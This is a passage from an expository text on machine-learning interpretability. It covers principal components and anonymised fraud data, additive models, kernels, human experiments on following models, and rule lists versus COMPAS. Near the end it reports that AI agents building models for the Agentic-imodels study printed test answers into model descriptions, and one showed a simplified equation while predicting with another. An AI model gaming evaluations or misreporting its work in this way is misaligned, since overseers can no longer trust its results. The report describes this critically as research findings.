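Because of the middle term, the effect of the amount depends on the usual amount. A sum of one curve per component therefore generally can't be rewritten as a sum of one curve per original input. Additive models are easy to read because each input has a separate effect, but this is only guaranteed for the quantities the engineer fed in.

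*Principal Components for Neural Network Initialization* (Nguyen, Phan and colleagues, 2025) discusses neural networks trained on principal components. Many explanation methods change one input at a time and record how the output changes. If they change components instead, the results have to be divided among the original inputs using the loadings. Nguyen and colleagues call this an approximation because principal component analysis can't be fully reversed after components are dropped. Dropping components does prevent exact recovery of the original inputs from those that remain, but anyone who has the loadings can treat the analysis and the network as a single program and change the original inputs directly.

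Nguyen and colleagues propose almost exactly this remedy. They copy the loadings into the network's first layer, hold that layer fixed while the later layers train, and then train all the layers together. They note that if the first layer stays fixed throughout, the network performs the same as one trained on separately computed components. So the extra difficulty came from keeping the loadings outside the network. An engineer can easily change that, but the rest of the network remains as hard to follow as before.

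### When the dropped component matters

Principal component analysis ranks components by variance, without using the outcome that the model is meant to predict. *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019) warns that the components with the most variance may be irrelevant to that outcome.

Suppose fraud depends on whether a payment is out of line with the cardholder's habits, that is, on $z_1 - z_2$. This difference is $c_2$ multiplied by 1.41, and it is uncorrelated with $c_1$. Keeping only $c_1$ would preserve 90% of the variance and leave a linear model no better than guessing. Consider two payments:

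| | Amount | Usual amount | $c_1$ | $c_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large payment by a fairly modest spender | 2.00 | −0.50 | 1.06 | 1.77 |
| Ordinary payment by a fairly big spender | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.06 | 0 |

The payments are identical on $c_1$. The standard deviation of $c_2$ is only 0.45, so the suspicious payment is about four standard deviations from the average on $c_2$, although its amount is only two standard deviations from the average. Jolliffe and Cadima mention that the last few components may be of interest for detecting outliers, which is often what fraud detection involves.

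Once $c_2$ is dropped, mapping the weights back always gives equal weights on the two inputs, because $c_1$ alone allows no other split. As with ridge regression on "wire" and "transfer", the equality comes from the procedure. Unlike hashing, dropping components is easy to avoid when there are few of them. An engineer can keep them all, or choose them by how well they predict the outcome. *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* also describes methods that combine finding the components with fitting the model.

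### Income in dollars beside age in years

Because the analysis looks for variance, it also depends on units. Suppose incomes have a standard deviation of 20,000 dollars, ages have one of 15 years, and their correlation is 0.3. The first component then depends on how someone has recorded the income:

| Inputs | Loading of income | Loading of age | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income in dollars, age in years | 1.00 | 0.0002 | over 99.9999% |
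| Income in thousands of dollars, age in years | 0.92 | 0.39 | 70% |
| Both standardised | 0.71 | 0.71 | 65% |

The people and their incomes are the same in every row. With income in dollars, the first component is almost entirely income. An engineer who kept only that component would seem to have preserved nearly all the information, but would have discarded nearly everything about age. Changing the unit to thousands of dollars makes the first component a mixture of income and age.

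An engineer could make the same mistake with the card data. The amounts have a standard deviation of 250, while the least variable component has a standard deviation of 0.33. If the engineer ran a second principal component analysis on V1 to V28 and the amount without standardising them, the first component would be almost entirely the amount.

Jolliffe and Cadima recommend standardising when inputs have different units, so that the components don't depend on the choice of units. However, standardised data often need more components to reach the same share of variance. Standardising also treats one standard deviation of income as counting as much as one of age, which may be reasonable but doesn't follow from the data. With two standardised inputs, the loadings are 0.71 in size whatever the correlation, so they don't show which input matters more.

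### A readable model of unnamed quantities

Several research groups have compared readable and opaque models on the fraud data, which makes the data useful for studying opacity. They mostly report the AUROC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen fraud higher than a randomly chosen honest payment. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Accuracy would be almost useless, because a program that approved every payment would be right 99.83% of the time.

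*InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) introduced a free software package that includes the Explainable Boosting Machine, an additive model that uses boosted trees to learn a curve for each input. Training adjusts one curve at a time, in rotation, in very small steps. The model can also include terms for pairs of inputs, which a person can view as heat maps. To score a payment, the program looks up the value on each curve or heat map, adds these values, and converts the total into a probability, so a list of the values explains the decision exactly.

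Opaque competitors include XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees, and random forests. Logistic regression, by contrast, is a weighted sum converted into a probability. The table gives the AUROC from the 2019 paper, from a later comparison on InterpretML's project page, and from Fazel, Bakhtiary and Bigdeli (2026), in *Improving Credit Card Fraud Detection with an Optimized Explainable Boosting Machine*:

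| Model | 2019 paper | Project page | 2026 study, 18 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive model with pairs | 0.975 | 0.981 | 0.983 |
| XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.981 | 0.977 |
| Logistic regression | 0.979 | 0.979 | 0.979 |
| Random forest | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.976 |
| Single decision tree | not tested | not tested | 0.924 |

In the 2019 paper, the additive model scored slightly below XGBoost. Nori and colleagues used default settings that favoured speed, and later versions of the software presumably improved on them. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (Liyanage and Thayasivam, 2025) reports 0.983 with the default settings. Its model caught 97 of the 123 frauds in the test data and wrongly flagged 10 of 71,079 honest payments.

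The project page gives a margin of 0.003 for both the additive model and XGBoost, so most of the gaps at the top of the table mean little. The 2026 comparison may also favour the additive model, because Fazel and colleagues used it to choose the 18 inputs. With those inputs, XGBoost caught 82% of the frauds and the additive model 76%, but 19% of XGBoost's alarms were false, against 8% for the additive model, so a bank might prefer either. Still, a readable type of model loses little or no accuracy on these data, and even an additive model with three inputs reached 0.975.

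The readable model is still hard to understand. Fazel and colleagues show how it classified one fraudulent payment, which it gave a 92.7% probability of being fraud. V14, with a value of −3.46, raised the score most, and V12 and V4 also contributed strongly. This describes the arithmetic correctly, but an investigator would learn nothing about the payment from it. Even the minus sign is arbitrary. As Jolliffe and Cadima explain, reversing the signs of all the loadings gives an equally valid component, and different software may produce either version. A low V14 could therefore mean too much of something or too little.

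Correlations between the columns give some clues to what the components contain. For each input, Fazel and colleagues calculated the factor by which correlation with other columns inflates the variance of its weight, the same factor that reached 10,000 in the superconductor model. The factor for the amount is 11.5, so the other columns account for about 91% of its variation. The original inputs therefore probably included the amount in some form, or quantities close to it. V2 has the next highest factor, 3.9. Since principal components are uncorrelated with one another, V2 is probably closely related to the amount.

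Principal components have no linear correlation across all the payments, but they can still be related in other ways and overlap in what they reveal about the few fraudulent ones. Fazel and colleagues found a moderate relationship between V21 and V22 using measures that also detect nonlinear relationships. By one such measure, V17 was more closely related to fraud than V12 was, yet V17 ranked only 22nd among the additive model's inputs, and leaving it out did no harm, presumably because other components carried much of the same evidence.

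### Secrecy that looks like complexity

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues say they withheld the original inputs for confidentiality. The data came from a collaboration between a Belgian university and the payments company Worldline. Anyone there who still has the loadings could rewrite the logistic regression, which scores only 0.002 below the best model on InterpretML's page, exactly in terms of the original inputs. The result might be a long list of weights, with the usual problems of correlated inputs, but each weight would belong to a named input. For the public, the same model is opaque because of secrecy, the first cause of opacity on Burrell's list, and a simpler model wouldn't help.

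*Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) also explicitly assumes that someone has kept the loadings when it explains a model trained on components. The loadings take almost no storage, since 28 components of 28 inputs need only 784 numbers.

Publishing the loadings would make the model readable, but if V1 to V28 are all the components, it would also let anyone reverse the analysis and recover the standardised inputs of every payment, which the researchers wanted to protect. They could instead have described each component in words, for example by naming the two or three inputs with the largest loadings. Investigators would then have known roughly what V14 represents, and nobody could have used the descriptions to reconstruct individual payments, although fraudsters might also have learned what to avoid.

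### Models are only as readable as their inputs

The fraud model is an extreme case of a more general problem. Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Need for Interpretable Features* that models are "only as interpretable as their features". They count principal components as unreadable unless they come with an explanation of the inputs behind them.

Their evidence comes from five projects in which they introduced models to people who were experts in their own fields but not in machine learning. In one, social workers had to decide which reports of possible child abuse to investigate. A linear model with more than 400 inputs gave them a risk score from 1 to 20, along with the contribution of each input. Most of the confusion and distrust concerned the inputs, even though people had chosen them by hand and described them in ordinary language. One input was whether the child's role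 was "sibling", and the social workers saw it listed as false. In another case, missing birth dates for both parents lowered the risk score considerably, and an expert could not imagine why that would protect a child.

Even inputs with names can be hard to understand, and different people need different things from them. The engineer who maintains a model may be happy with "x12" if it predicts well. Security analysts in another project found the original network logs more useful than the numbers computed from them, because the logs showed which internet domains a suspect machine had contacted. Zytek and colleagues conclude that engineers should often undo their conversions before showing anyone an explanation, for example by turning standardised values back into ordinary units. They add that common software libraries make it easy to convert inputs for a model but often lack tools to convert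 them back. These conclusions come more from experience than from measurement, but they fit the fraud data well.

There is also evidence that components can make a model easier to understand. *Transforming Feature Space to Interpret Machine Learning Models* (Brenning, 2021) studied a random forest that detects rock glaciers, masses of creeping, ice-rich ground with no ice visible on the surface. The data describe 1,000 places in the Chilean Andes, half of them on rock glaciers. Six of the 46 inputs describe the terrain. The other 40 measure stripes in satellite images at different widths and settings, and many are near-duplicates. The typical input has a correlation of 0.92 with its closest match.

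Brenning considered 46 separate plots of how each input affects the prediction too many for anyone to summarise, and so computed principal components of the 40 image inputs alone. The first two held 72.2% of those inputs' variance, and experts could interpret the main components. The first is roughly an average of all 40 inputs and measures how striped the ground looks. High values of the second indicate irregular patterns without a clear, repeated stripe. Plots for these components showed that the model tends to predict a rock glacier where the ground is strongly striped, but not where the pattern is irregular. Irregular patterns may be more typical of gullies or jagged rock.

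Brenning did not train the random forest on these components. It used the original inputs, and the components served only to display what it had learned. To do this, the software converts each set of component values back into original inputs and passes them to the model:

$$\hat{g}(w) = \hat{f}\left(T^{-1}(w)\right)$$

Here $\hat{f}$ is the trained model, $w$ is a list of component values, and $T^{-1}$ reverses the analysis. The model doesn't change, so its accuracy stays the same. A random forest trained on components instead was right 79.1% of the time, compared with 80.1% for the original. The difference is small, but Brenning reports it can be larger in other applications.

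This worked because Brenning had the loadings, the 40 image inputs measured closely related properties, and analyzing those inputs separately kept stripes and slopes out of the same components. Analyzing all 46 inputs together gave components with somewhat mixed meanings. The study didn't test whether other experts would choose the same names, or whether the names would help them predict the model's output. But it does show that components don't always make a model harder to understand, and can make it easier when inputs are numerous and redundant. The fraud data probably lack some of these advantages, since payment records tend to contain inputs of very different kinds.

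### Components with fewer inputs

Even when the loadings are available, a component with a thousand of them is hard to describe. Sparse principal component analysis sets many loadings to exactly zero. In one version that Jolliffe and Cadima describe, the computer still looks for the weighted sum with the most variance, but the absolute sizes of the loadings may not add up to more than a chosen limit:

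$$\sum_{j} |a_j| \le \tau$$

Lowering the limit $\tau$ sets more loadings to zero. The remaining sum is easier to name but captures less variance, and the engineer decides how much variance to give up.

Jolliffe and Cadima illustrate how much variance is lost by simplifying components, using winter air pressure at 1,008 points across the northern hemisphere. The first ordinary component accounts for 21% of the variance and involves pressure differences over the Atlantic and, to a lesser extent, the Pacific. The sparse version drops many points, describes only the north-south difference in the Atlantic, and accounts for 17%. The second component still accounts for 13% after the same treatment, so simplifying it lost almost no variance.

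The ordinary components in this example are also quite readable, despite their 1,008 loadings, because meteorologists can draw the loadings on a map and recognise a known weather pattern. A mixture of payment times, shop categories and countries can't be drawn on a map in this way, so sparse components would probably help more with fraud data than with weather data.

Another option is rotation, which recombines the components the engineer has kept so that their loadings are easier to interpret. Rotation preserves the total variance of these components, but it usually doesn't make any loadings exactly zero, and the result can look quite different if the engineer keeps one more component.

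*Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* uses the components only to choose among the original inputs. It selects the eight components with eigenvalues of at least 1, finds the inputs with unusually large loadings in them, and trains the model on those inputs, which keep their names and units. But the choice depends on variance, so an input that varies little may drop out even if it is the best sign of fraud.

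### The kernel trick

Some models gain power by adding dimensions instead of removing them. Lecture slides from Utrecht University quote Corinna Cortes and Vladimir Vapnik's 1995 description of the support vector machine, which maps the inputs to a space with very many dimensions and separates the classes there with a linear boundary. That boundary can be curved in terms of the original inputs.

Burrell's spam filter shows how large such a space can become. With a single weight for each of its 1,899 words, it can't represent the fact that "wire" is more suspicious next to "urgent". Adding every pair would allow this. The number of products of two inputs, including each input multiplied by itself, is

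$$\frac{1{,}899 \times 1{,}900}{2} = 1{,}804{,}050$$

Multiplying a yes-or-no input by itself doesn't change it, so the inputs are the 1,899 original words plus 1,802,151 pairs of words. Printing the weights would take about 30,000 pages, up from 32.

The kernel trick avoids calculating the products one by one. Suppose two emails share 12 of the listed words. Squaring 12 gives 144. Comparing the emails product by product gives the same answer: 12 shared words, plus 66 shared pairs counted twice each, because the square contains every pair in both orders. In symbols,

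$$K(x, z) = (x \cdot z)^2 = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} x_i x_j\, z_i z_j$$

where $x \cdot z$ is the number of words that the emails share. The computer needs only the left-hand calculation, yet it gets the effect of working with all 1.8 million products.

A support vector machine stores some of its training emails and scores a new one by its similarity to them:

$$\text{score} = b + \sum_{i} \alpha_i\, K(x_i, x)$$

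Training sets the number $b$ and a weight $\alpha_i$ for each stored email, positive for spam and negative for ordinary mail. The program stores no weight for "wire" or for the pair "wire" and "urgent", but for this kernel a person could calculate such weights from the stored emails. An email with 120 of the listed words would then have 7,260 contributions to its score, 120 from words and 7,140 from pairs. The kernel trick saves computing time and leaves out the list of weights, but there are this many contributions because the model includes every pair.

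The popular radial kernel, which measures similarity by distance, corresponds to infinitely many products, so they can't even be listed. Engineers can also apply the kernel trick to principal component analysis, which lets the components follow curved patterns. In *Local Explanation of Dimensionality Reduction*, Bardos, Mollas and colleagues (2022) consider ordinary principal component analysis readable, because its loadings show how each input affects each component, but they call the version with polynomial or radial kernels uninterpretable. To explain a particular case, they fit a linear model to each component using similar cases. This gives approximate loadings for that case, which may differ from those for another case.

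The additive model for card fraud, however, has only 435 possible pairs among its 30 inputs, and the best settings Fazel and colleagues found limited it to 20. A person can look at a heat map for each of the 20 pairs, although on these data the axes would still have names like V14.

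## Experiments on how much of a model people can follow

A person can look through an additive model's 20 heat maps but may still be unable to work out what the model will predict. Several research groups have tested this by giving people models of different sizes and checking what people could do with each one.

### Apartment prices from two inputs or eight

The largest of these studies had 3,800 participants in four experiments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked people online to estimate the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a linear model. The simpler version of the model used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area:

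$$\text{price} = 350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + 1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - 260{,}000$$

The smaller version predicts a price of 1,015,000 dollars for a one-bathroom apartment of 925 square feet. The larger version kept the smaller version's three numbers and added weights for six more inputs, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. The extra inputs hardly improved the predictions, and both versions explained 82% of the variation in prices. The researchers picked ordinary apartments for which the two versions gave the same prediction to the nearest 100,000 dollars, so any difference in people's behaviour had to come from how the model looked.

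The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Four groups of about 250 saw either the two-input or the eight-input model, with its weights either visible or hidden. A fifth group had no model. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment. After ten practice apartments, participants went through twelve new ones. For each, those with a model first guessed what it would predict, then saw its prediction and estimated the price themselves.

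The first guess tests simulatability, and the group with the visible two-input model did best by a wide margin (t = −12.06, or about 0.9 standard deviations better than the other three groups together). The published test statistics also imply the gaps between individual groups:

| Model | Average error in guessing its predictions, compared with the visible two-input model |
|---|---|
| Two inputs, hidden weights | 0.6 standard deviations larger |
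| Eight inputs, hidden weights | 0.9 standard deviations larger |
| Eight inputs, visible weights | 1.1 standard deviations larger |

Seeing the weights helped people a lot when the model had two inputs, but with eight it didn't help and may have made them slightly worse. The eight-input sum is longer, and it also has a negative weight for the total number of rooms, an oddity that correlated inputs tend to produce. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues acknowledge that this weight may have confused people. The six extra inputs added almost no accuracy, so the designer of such a model could have avoided the difficulty by leaving them out.

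Understanding the model better didn't help people use it. On ordinary apartments, people with the visible two-input model strayed as far from their model's predictions as people with the hidden eight-input model did from theirs (p = 0.5). Both groups would have done better, on average, by copying their model.

### Missing a mistake in plain sight

The last two apartments exposed a weakness in the model, which adds $350,000 per bathroom no matter how few bedrooms there are. The two-input model priced one of them, an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, at $1,516,000. Someone who can see the weight for bathrooms should be able to notice that this is too high.

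People who saw the weights stayed closer to the inflated price than people who didn't (F = 8.81, p = 0.003), the opposite of what we would expect if visible models helped people catch errors. Based on the published figures, the difference was small, at about $37,000, or 0.19 standard deviations. In the second experiment, 750 new participants saw prices divided by ten to match typical American ones. The difference was then about $6,700, or a third of a standard deviation, on an apartment priced at roughly $150,000.

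Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two explanations. One was information overload, in which the numbers on the screen distract people from the odd apartment. The other was anchoring, in which people who could predict the model well may have stuck close to its inflated price because they had just written it down as their first guess.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before learning that there was a model, and the difference disappeared (p = 0.85). The fourth experiment had 800 people and used only the two-input model. It no longer asked them to guess the model's prediction, which removed that source of anchoring. The difference returned, again at about a third of a standard deviation. But half of the participants also saw a red warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual, and among them, showing the weights made no significant difference.

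These results are consistent with information overload but don't establish it. The warning drew attention to the problem, so it would have helped people who had missed it for any reason, including too much trust in a calculation they could check. Two weights and a constant are also not much information. If overload were the only cause, people should have been clearly worse at catching mistakes with eight visible weights than with two, but the researchers saw no strong effect of the number of inputs.

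The researchers had found the flaw by reading the weights, so they knew which apartments to invent. A readable model can therefore help someone who has time to look for its weaknesses, even if it distracts people pricing one apartment after another.

### Running a model by hand

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) compared three types of model by giving each of 1,000 people a decision tree, a logistic regression and a tiny neural network with three neurons per hidden layer. The inputs had letters instead of names, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. For the regression and the network, a worksheet led people through each multiplication and addition.

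Participants first ran each model on one case. The researchers then changed one input slightly and asked "what if": what would the model's answer be now? People could see their earlier calculations but had no blanks for redoing them. The correct answers were "yes" and "no" equally often, so guessing would get about 465 of 930 right. The analysis covers the 930 people who passed an addition check and said they had really tried:

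| Model | Ran it correctly | Correct on "what if" | Correct on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

For the network, the "what if" result is statistically indistinguishable from guessing (p = 0.78). That p-value includes a strict correction for 28 tests. Without the correction, it would be about 0.03, so people may have done slightly better than guessing.

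People calculated the network's output about as well as the regression's, presumably because both tasks only require following instructions for arithmetic. They did worse with the network on the "what if" task, because a changed input affects a regression's total through a single weight but passes through several neurons in a network, so people can reuse little of their earlier calculation. Someone can therefore carry out every step of a network correctly and still not know what it would output for a slightly different input.

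All three types of model classified the test data perfectly, so the network was harder to follow but no more accurate. However, Slack and colleagues had made the data simple enough for this to happen, and real data are often harder to classify.

### Counting operations

To compare the sizes of such different models, Slack and colleagues counted the operations a program performs to reach one answer. At each question in a tree, the program looks up a value, checks whether it has reached a leaf, and makes a comparison. Reaching the leaf takes two more operations, so a case that passes through $d$ questions needs $3d + 2$ operations. The count can therefore differ between cases in the same tree. In the paper's example, one case passes through five questions and needs 17 operations, while another passes through ten and needs 32.

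People took longer as the count rose, and some spent more than 30 minutes on a network. Accuracy fell clearly with the count only for trees, but the regressions and networks covered narrower ranges of counts, which may have hidden a similar trend. Those two ranges also didn't overlap, so it's unclear from these data whether people struggled with the networks because of the type of model or its higher count.

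Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle to follow more than about 100 operations, but this is a rough guess because only the neural networks they tested required that many. If it's about right, people could still follow a decision from a tree twenty questions deep, which takes 62 operations. They would struggle to follow how Burrell's classroom spam filter scores an email with 120 listed words, which takes 119 additions.

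### Longer rules and new concepts

Sets of if-then rules are also readable models. For *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) wrote rule sets of 2, 5 or 10 lines by hand to resemble machine-learned ones. The rules recommended food or medicine for aliens, again so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. The researchers recruited 900 people for six experiments and kept the 367 who did well enough on practice questions.

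Each extra line added about one second to the time people needed for a correct answer. Each newly defined concept, a named combination of conditions that later rules refer to, added about six seconds. People were 8 to 13 seconds faster when they saw these combinations written out in full instead of named. A principal component is also a newly defined concept, usually a much more complicated one, so naming components may help less than one would hope.

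None of these kinds of complexity had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, and think this is why the effects appeared in response times instead. Ten lines are also few enough to check one by one. The type of question mattered more than the length of the rules. People were slower and less accurate when asked whether a changed input would change the answer, much as in the "what if" task.

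A newer experiment also found little effect of size. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) had 340 people predict how a small neural network would classify wines or mushrooms. Participants saw a simple approximation of the network: a tree two or three questions deep, a linear model with three or six weights, or both. The size of the approximation had no significant effect.

The task differs from the one in the apartment experiments, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. Working out a price requires the whole sum, while choosing between two classes often requires only the largest contributions. This study also covered a narrower range of sizes, and with a minimum of 20 people per condition, it could easily have missed a modest effect.

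Its clearer results compare two forms of approximation, trees and weights. When people could see the approximation, they predicted the mushroom network's output correctly 78.7% of the time with a tree and 65.6% with weights. When they had to predict the wine network's output from memory, they were correct 72.3% of the time after studying weights and 63.9% after studying a tree. Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest that the mushroom data suited trees because they were less linear. People found it much harder to change an outcome than to predict one. When they tried to alter one property of a wine so that the network would reclassify it, they succeeded 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with a tree.

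These figures probably overstate how well the general public can follow a model. Bin Rawshan and colleagues excluded another 300 people who failed a simple comprehension check, almost as many as took part, and Lage and colleagues dropped more than half of their recruits.

### Small models and a narrow task

Researchers keep the models in such experiments small because participants run out of time. Slack and colleagues had planned a data set with ten inputs, but cut the maximum to five after a pilot. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) reduced a credit data set from 23 inputs to 6 to reduce the effort required of participants. The experiments show that following a model by hand starts to become difficult with only a few inputs.

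Most of the tasks also test only simulatability, which is whether a person can predict a model's output. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes this as only one component of understanding a model. In its experiment, only some participants predicted the model well even when the explanations were fully correct.

### Professionals and assistants

Professional experience doesn't remove the difficulty. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) tested 42 professionals in decision-making roles on an additive model that predicts bicycle rentals from inputs such as temperature and wind speed. The researchers deliberately trained the model on too little data, so some of its curves were implausible. For example, one showed demand rising in strong wind.

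Participants studied the curves and received feedback on 16 cases, half of which the model predicted badly. On new cases their average error was 99 rentals, compared with 121 for the model. So, unlike many people in the apartment experiments, they corrected a model they could see. But they had seen it fail repeatedly, and they knew that few people cycle in strong winds. Every participant saw the curves, so it's unclear how much the curves helped.

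The same people answered only 48% of multiple-choice questions about the model correctly, where guessing would give 20%. Half of them could question a chat assistant based on a language model, while the rest were given prewritten questions and answers. The two groups scored 50% and 47%, respectively. With only 42 people, the experiment could have detected only a large difference, and participants made little use of either kind of help.

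Other results depend heavily on the task. In *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026), 25 people ranging from novices to experts correctly answered 83.2% of warm-up questions about reading an additive model's curves. Breast-cancer clinicians in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) received increasingly detailed explanations of a model's advice, and the most detailed ones raised the clinicians' reported mental demand.

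Xuan and colleagues had more success with an assistant that corrects people when they draw conclusions an explanation doesn't support. People often do this. For example, they may see that an input lowered a credit score and conclude that raising that input would help. The assistant points out the mistake and offers an explanation that does answer the person's question. In a study with 316 people, comprehension of a display of each input's importance rose from 49.3% to 76.0%. The assistant helped people read the display but did not make the network behind it easier to follow.

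### Language models as readers

If people can't follow a model, a language model might read it for them. In *Agentic-imodels*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave the language model GPT-4o printed descriptions of trained models and asked it questions such as what a model would predict for a given case, or which input value would produce a given output. It answered 69% of the questions correctly for linear regression, 66% for a tree with eight leaves, 49% for the Explainable Boosting Machine and 17% for TabPFN, a large pretrained network for tables. Descriptions that grew with the data were among the hardest to use, so length was a problem for GPT-4o as well as for people. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and stronger models may handle longer descriptions.

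Singh and colleagues then had AI agents write new types of model that would be both accurate and easy for a language model to read. One scored 71% and predicted nearly as well as TabPFN. It succeeded partly because it printed a simplified equation while predicting with a more precise one, so the reader was following an approximation. Some of the other new models printed the answers to test questions in their descriptions, which was cheating.

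It's unclear whether descriptions that suit a language model also suit people, and Singh and colleagues leave that question to future studies. *CoAX* (2026) varies the number of inputs from one to nine with simulated participants, and offers the results as hypotheses to test on people. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models standing in for human readers can answer without using the explanation. In that case, a correct answer shows that the language model could guess the output, but doesn't show whether the explanation would have helped a person.

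## Loan and reoffending models built from mixed records

Researchers used few inputs in these experiments so that people could cope. But real loan files and court records mix amounts, dates, counts, categories and blanks, and Burrell argues that handling many kinds of input makes a model's code more complex. Two public data sets help to show whether a model needs that complexity to predict well. One covers about 10,000 applications for home equity lines of credit (loans secured on a house), with 23 inputs each. The other covers 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their scores from COMPAS, a proprietary tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. For both data sets, researchers built models short enough to read and compared them with opaque alternatives.

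### How mixed records swell a model

Engineers turn each categorical field on a form into several yes-or-no columns, and do the same with numbers they divide into bands. In *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017) turned six attributes of the Florida defendants into 13 yes-or-no inputs, partly by dividing age into bands.

Missing values also add columns. In the loan data, the codes −7, −8 and −9 mark values that are missing for three different reasons, as Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*. One input is an external risk estimate, on which low scores mean high risk. A model that treated −9 as an ordinary score would rate an applicant without a score as riskier than everyone who has one. Engineers avoid this by giving each code its own column. *Efficient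 Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (2019) reports that such recoding turns the 23 loan inputs into 56.

Differences in units add less to a model's size, since standardising takes two numbers per input. But months, counts and percentages rarely have a constant effect per unit. Going from no late payments to one probably matters more than going from ten to eleven. To represent this, a model needs a curve or a set of bands instead of a single weight.

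The largest growth comes from interactions, in which one input changes the effect of another. Mixed records give good reason to expect them, because one entry often determines what another means. "Months since the last missed payment" has no meaning for someone who has never missed one. Among $n$ inputs there are

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

pairs that might interact, and the number of groups of three grows faster still:

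| Inputs | Pairs | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| 23 (loan data) | 253 | 1,771 |
| 56 (loan data after recoding) | 1,540 | 27,720 |
| 137 (COMPAS questions) | 9,316 | 419,220 |

The table counts what a model might contain. Nobody could read a model that used all of it, but an accurate one may need very little.

### Rudin's case against the trade-off

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that logistic regression and short rule lists often predict about as well as boosted trees, random forests and neural networks on structured records, provided the inputs mean something to a person and have been prepared sensibly. Many researchers assume that a readable model must be less accurate, which Rudin calls a "myth", at least for this kind of data. A well-known chart from the American defence research agency DARPA shows accuracy falling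 as models become easier to explain, but Rudin points out that its axes have no units and that it isn't based on any data.

Part of the argument is that comparisons between algorithms usually hold the data fixed, whereas in practice engineers look at a model's results, find mistakes in the data and train again. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from free-text repair tickets, inspection reports and accounting records of cables going back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of these data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Interpreting the results and reprocessing the data brought much larger gains, and the most accurate models the team found had only a few inputs, each with a clear meaning.

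Rudin also rejects the usual compromise of explaining an opaque model with a second, simpler one. If the second model agrees with the first in 90% of cases, its explanation is wrong in the other 10%, and even where the two agree they may rely on different inputs. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race had an effect in it, and concluded that COMPAS was biased. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear, so a linear approximation could use race as a proxy for something else even if COMPAS never uses race. Explanations can also conflict. Chen and colleagues describe a credit agency that might praise a customer for using little credit and also warn them about having too few accounts, and the customer can't tell which matters more without the formula.

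Rudin accepts that the claim has limits. The choice of algorithm matters a great deal for images and sound, which arrive as raw pixels and waveforms. *Interpretable machine learning* grants that extremely small models almost always lose some accuracy, and denies only that readability in general requires such a loss. Rudin also helped to build readable models for both the Florida data and the loan data, which means that much of the best-known evidence comes from the argument's main advocate. The data are public, though, so anyone can repeat the comparisons.

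### Three rules for predicting arrest

COMPAS dates from the 1990s. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, its input is based on 137 questions asked of defendants after arrest, such as how many of their friends take illegal drugs and whether their parents have ever been in jail. It returns a score from 1 to 10, labeled "low" for 1 to 4, "medium" for 5 to 7 and "high" for 8 to 10. The company that owns it keeps the formula secret.

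Angelino and colleagues asked whether a short list of if-then rules could do the same job. Their program, CORELS, looks for the list with the lowest value of

$$\text{share of training cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

$\lambda$ is the penalty for each rule. The researchers set it at 0.005, so an extra rule has to correct at least half a percent of the training cases, or about 31 of 6,217 people. The program builds rules from about 122 candidate conditions, such as "aged 18 to 20 and male". With 122 conditions, there are 1,771,440 possible ordered lists of three and more than 210 million of four.

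CORELS avoids checking every list by discarding unfinished ones early. Each rule applies only to people not covered by an earlier rule, so later rules can't undo earlier mistakes. If the mistakes so far plus the penalty for the number of rules exceed the total for the best complete list found so far, no list that begins that way can score better, and the program drops them all. It usually finds the best list within seconds and proves within about ten minutes that no other list scores better. Ordinary tree-building programs choose one split at a time and don't prove that their result is the best, so when a small tree does badly, an engineer can't tell whether small trees are inadequate or the program missed a good one.

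For the Florida data, CORELS found this list:

| Order | Condition | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Aged 18 to 20 and male | Arrest within two years |
| 2 | Otherwise, aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences | Arrest within two years |
| 3 | Otherwise, more than three prior offences | Arrest within two years |
| 4 | Everyone else | No arrest |

A man of 22 with two prior offences is too old for the first rule but meets both conditions of the second, so the list predicts an arrest. If he had only one prior offence, it would predict no arrest. "What if" questions like this are easy to answer from the list, whereas people in the experiments by Slack and colleagues answered them badly for neural networks.

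The list's oddities are just as easy to find. For a woman with two prior offences, it predicts no arrest at age 20, arrest from 21 to 23, and no arrest from 24 on, even if nothing else in her record changes. A judge who saw the list could reasonably object to that.

### How the list compares with COMPAS

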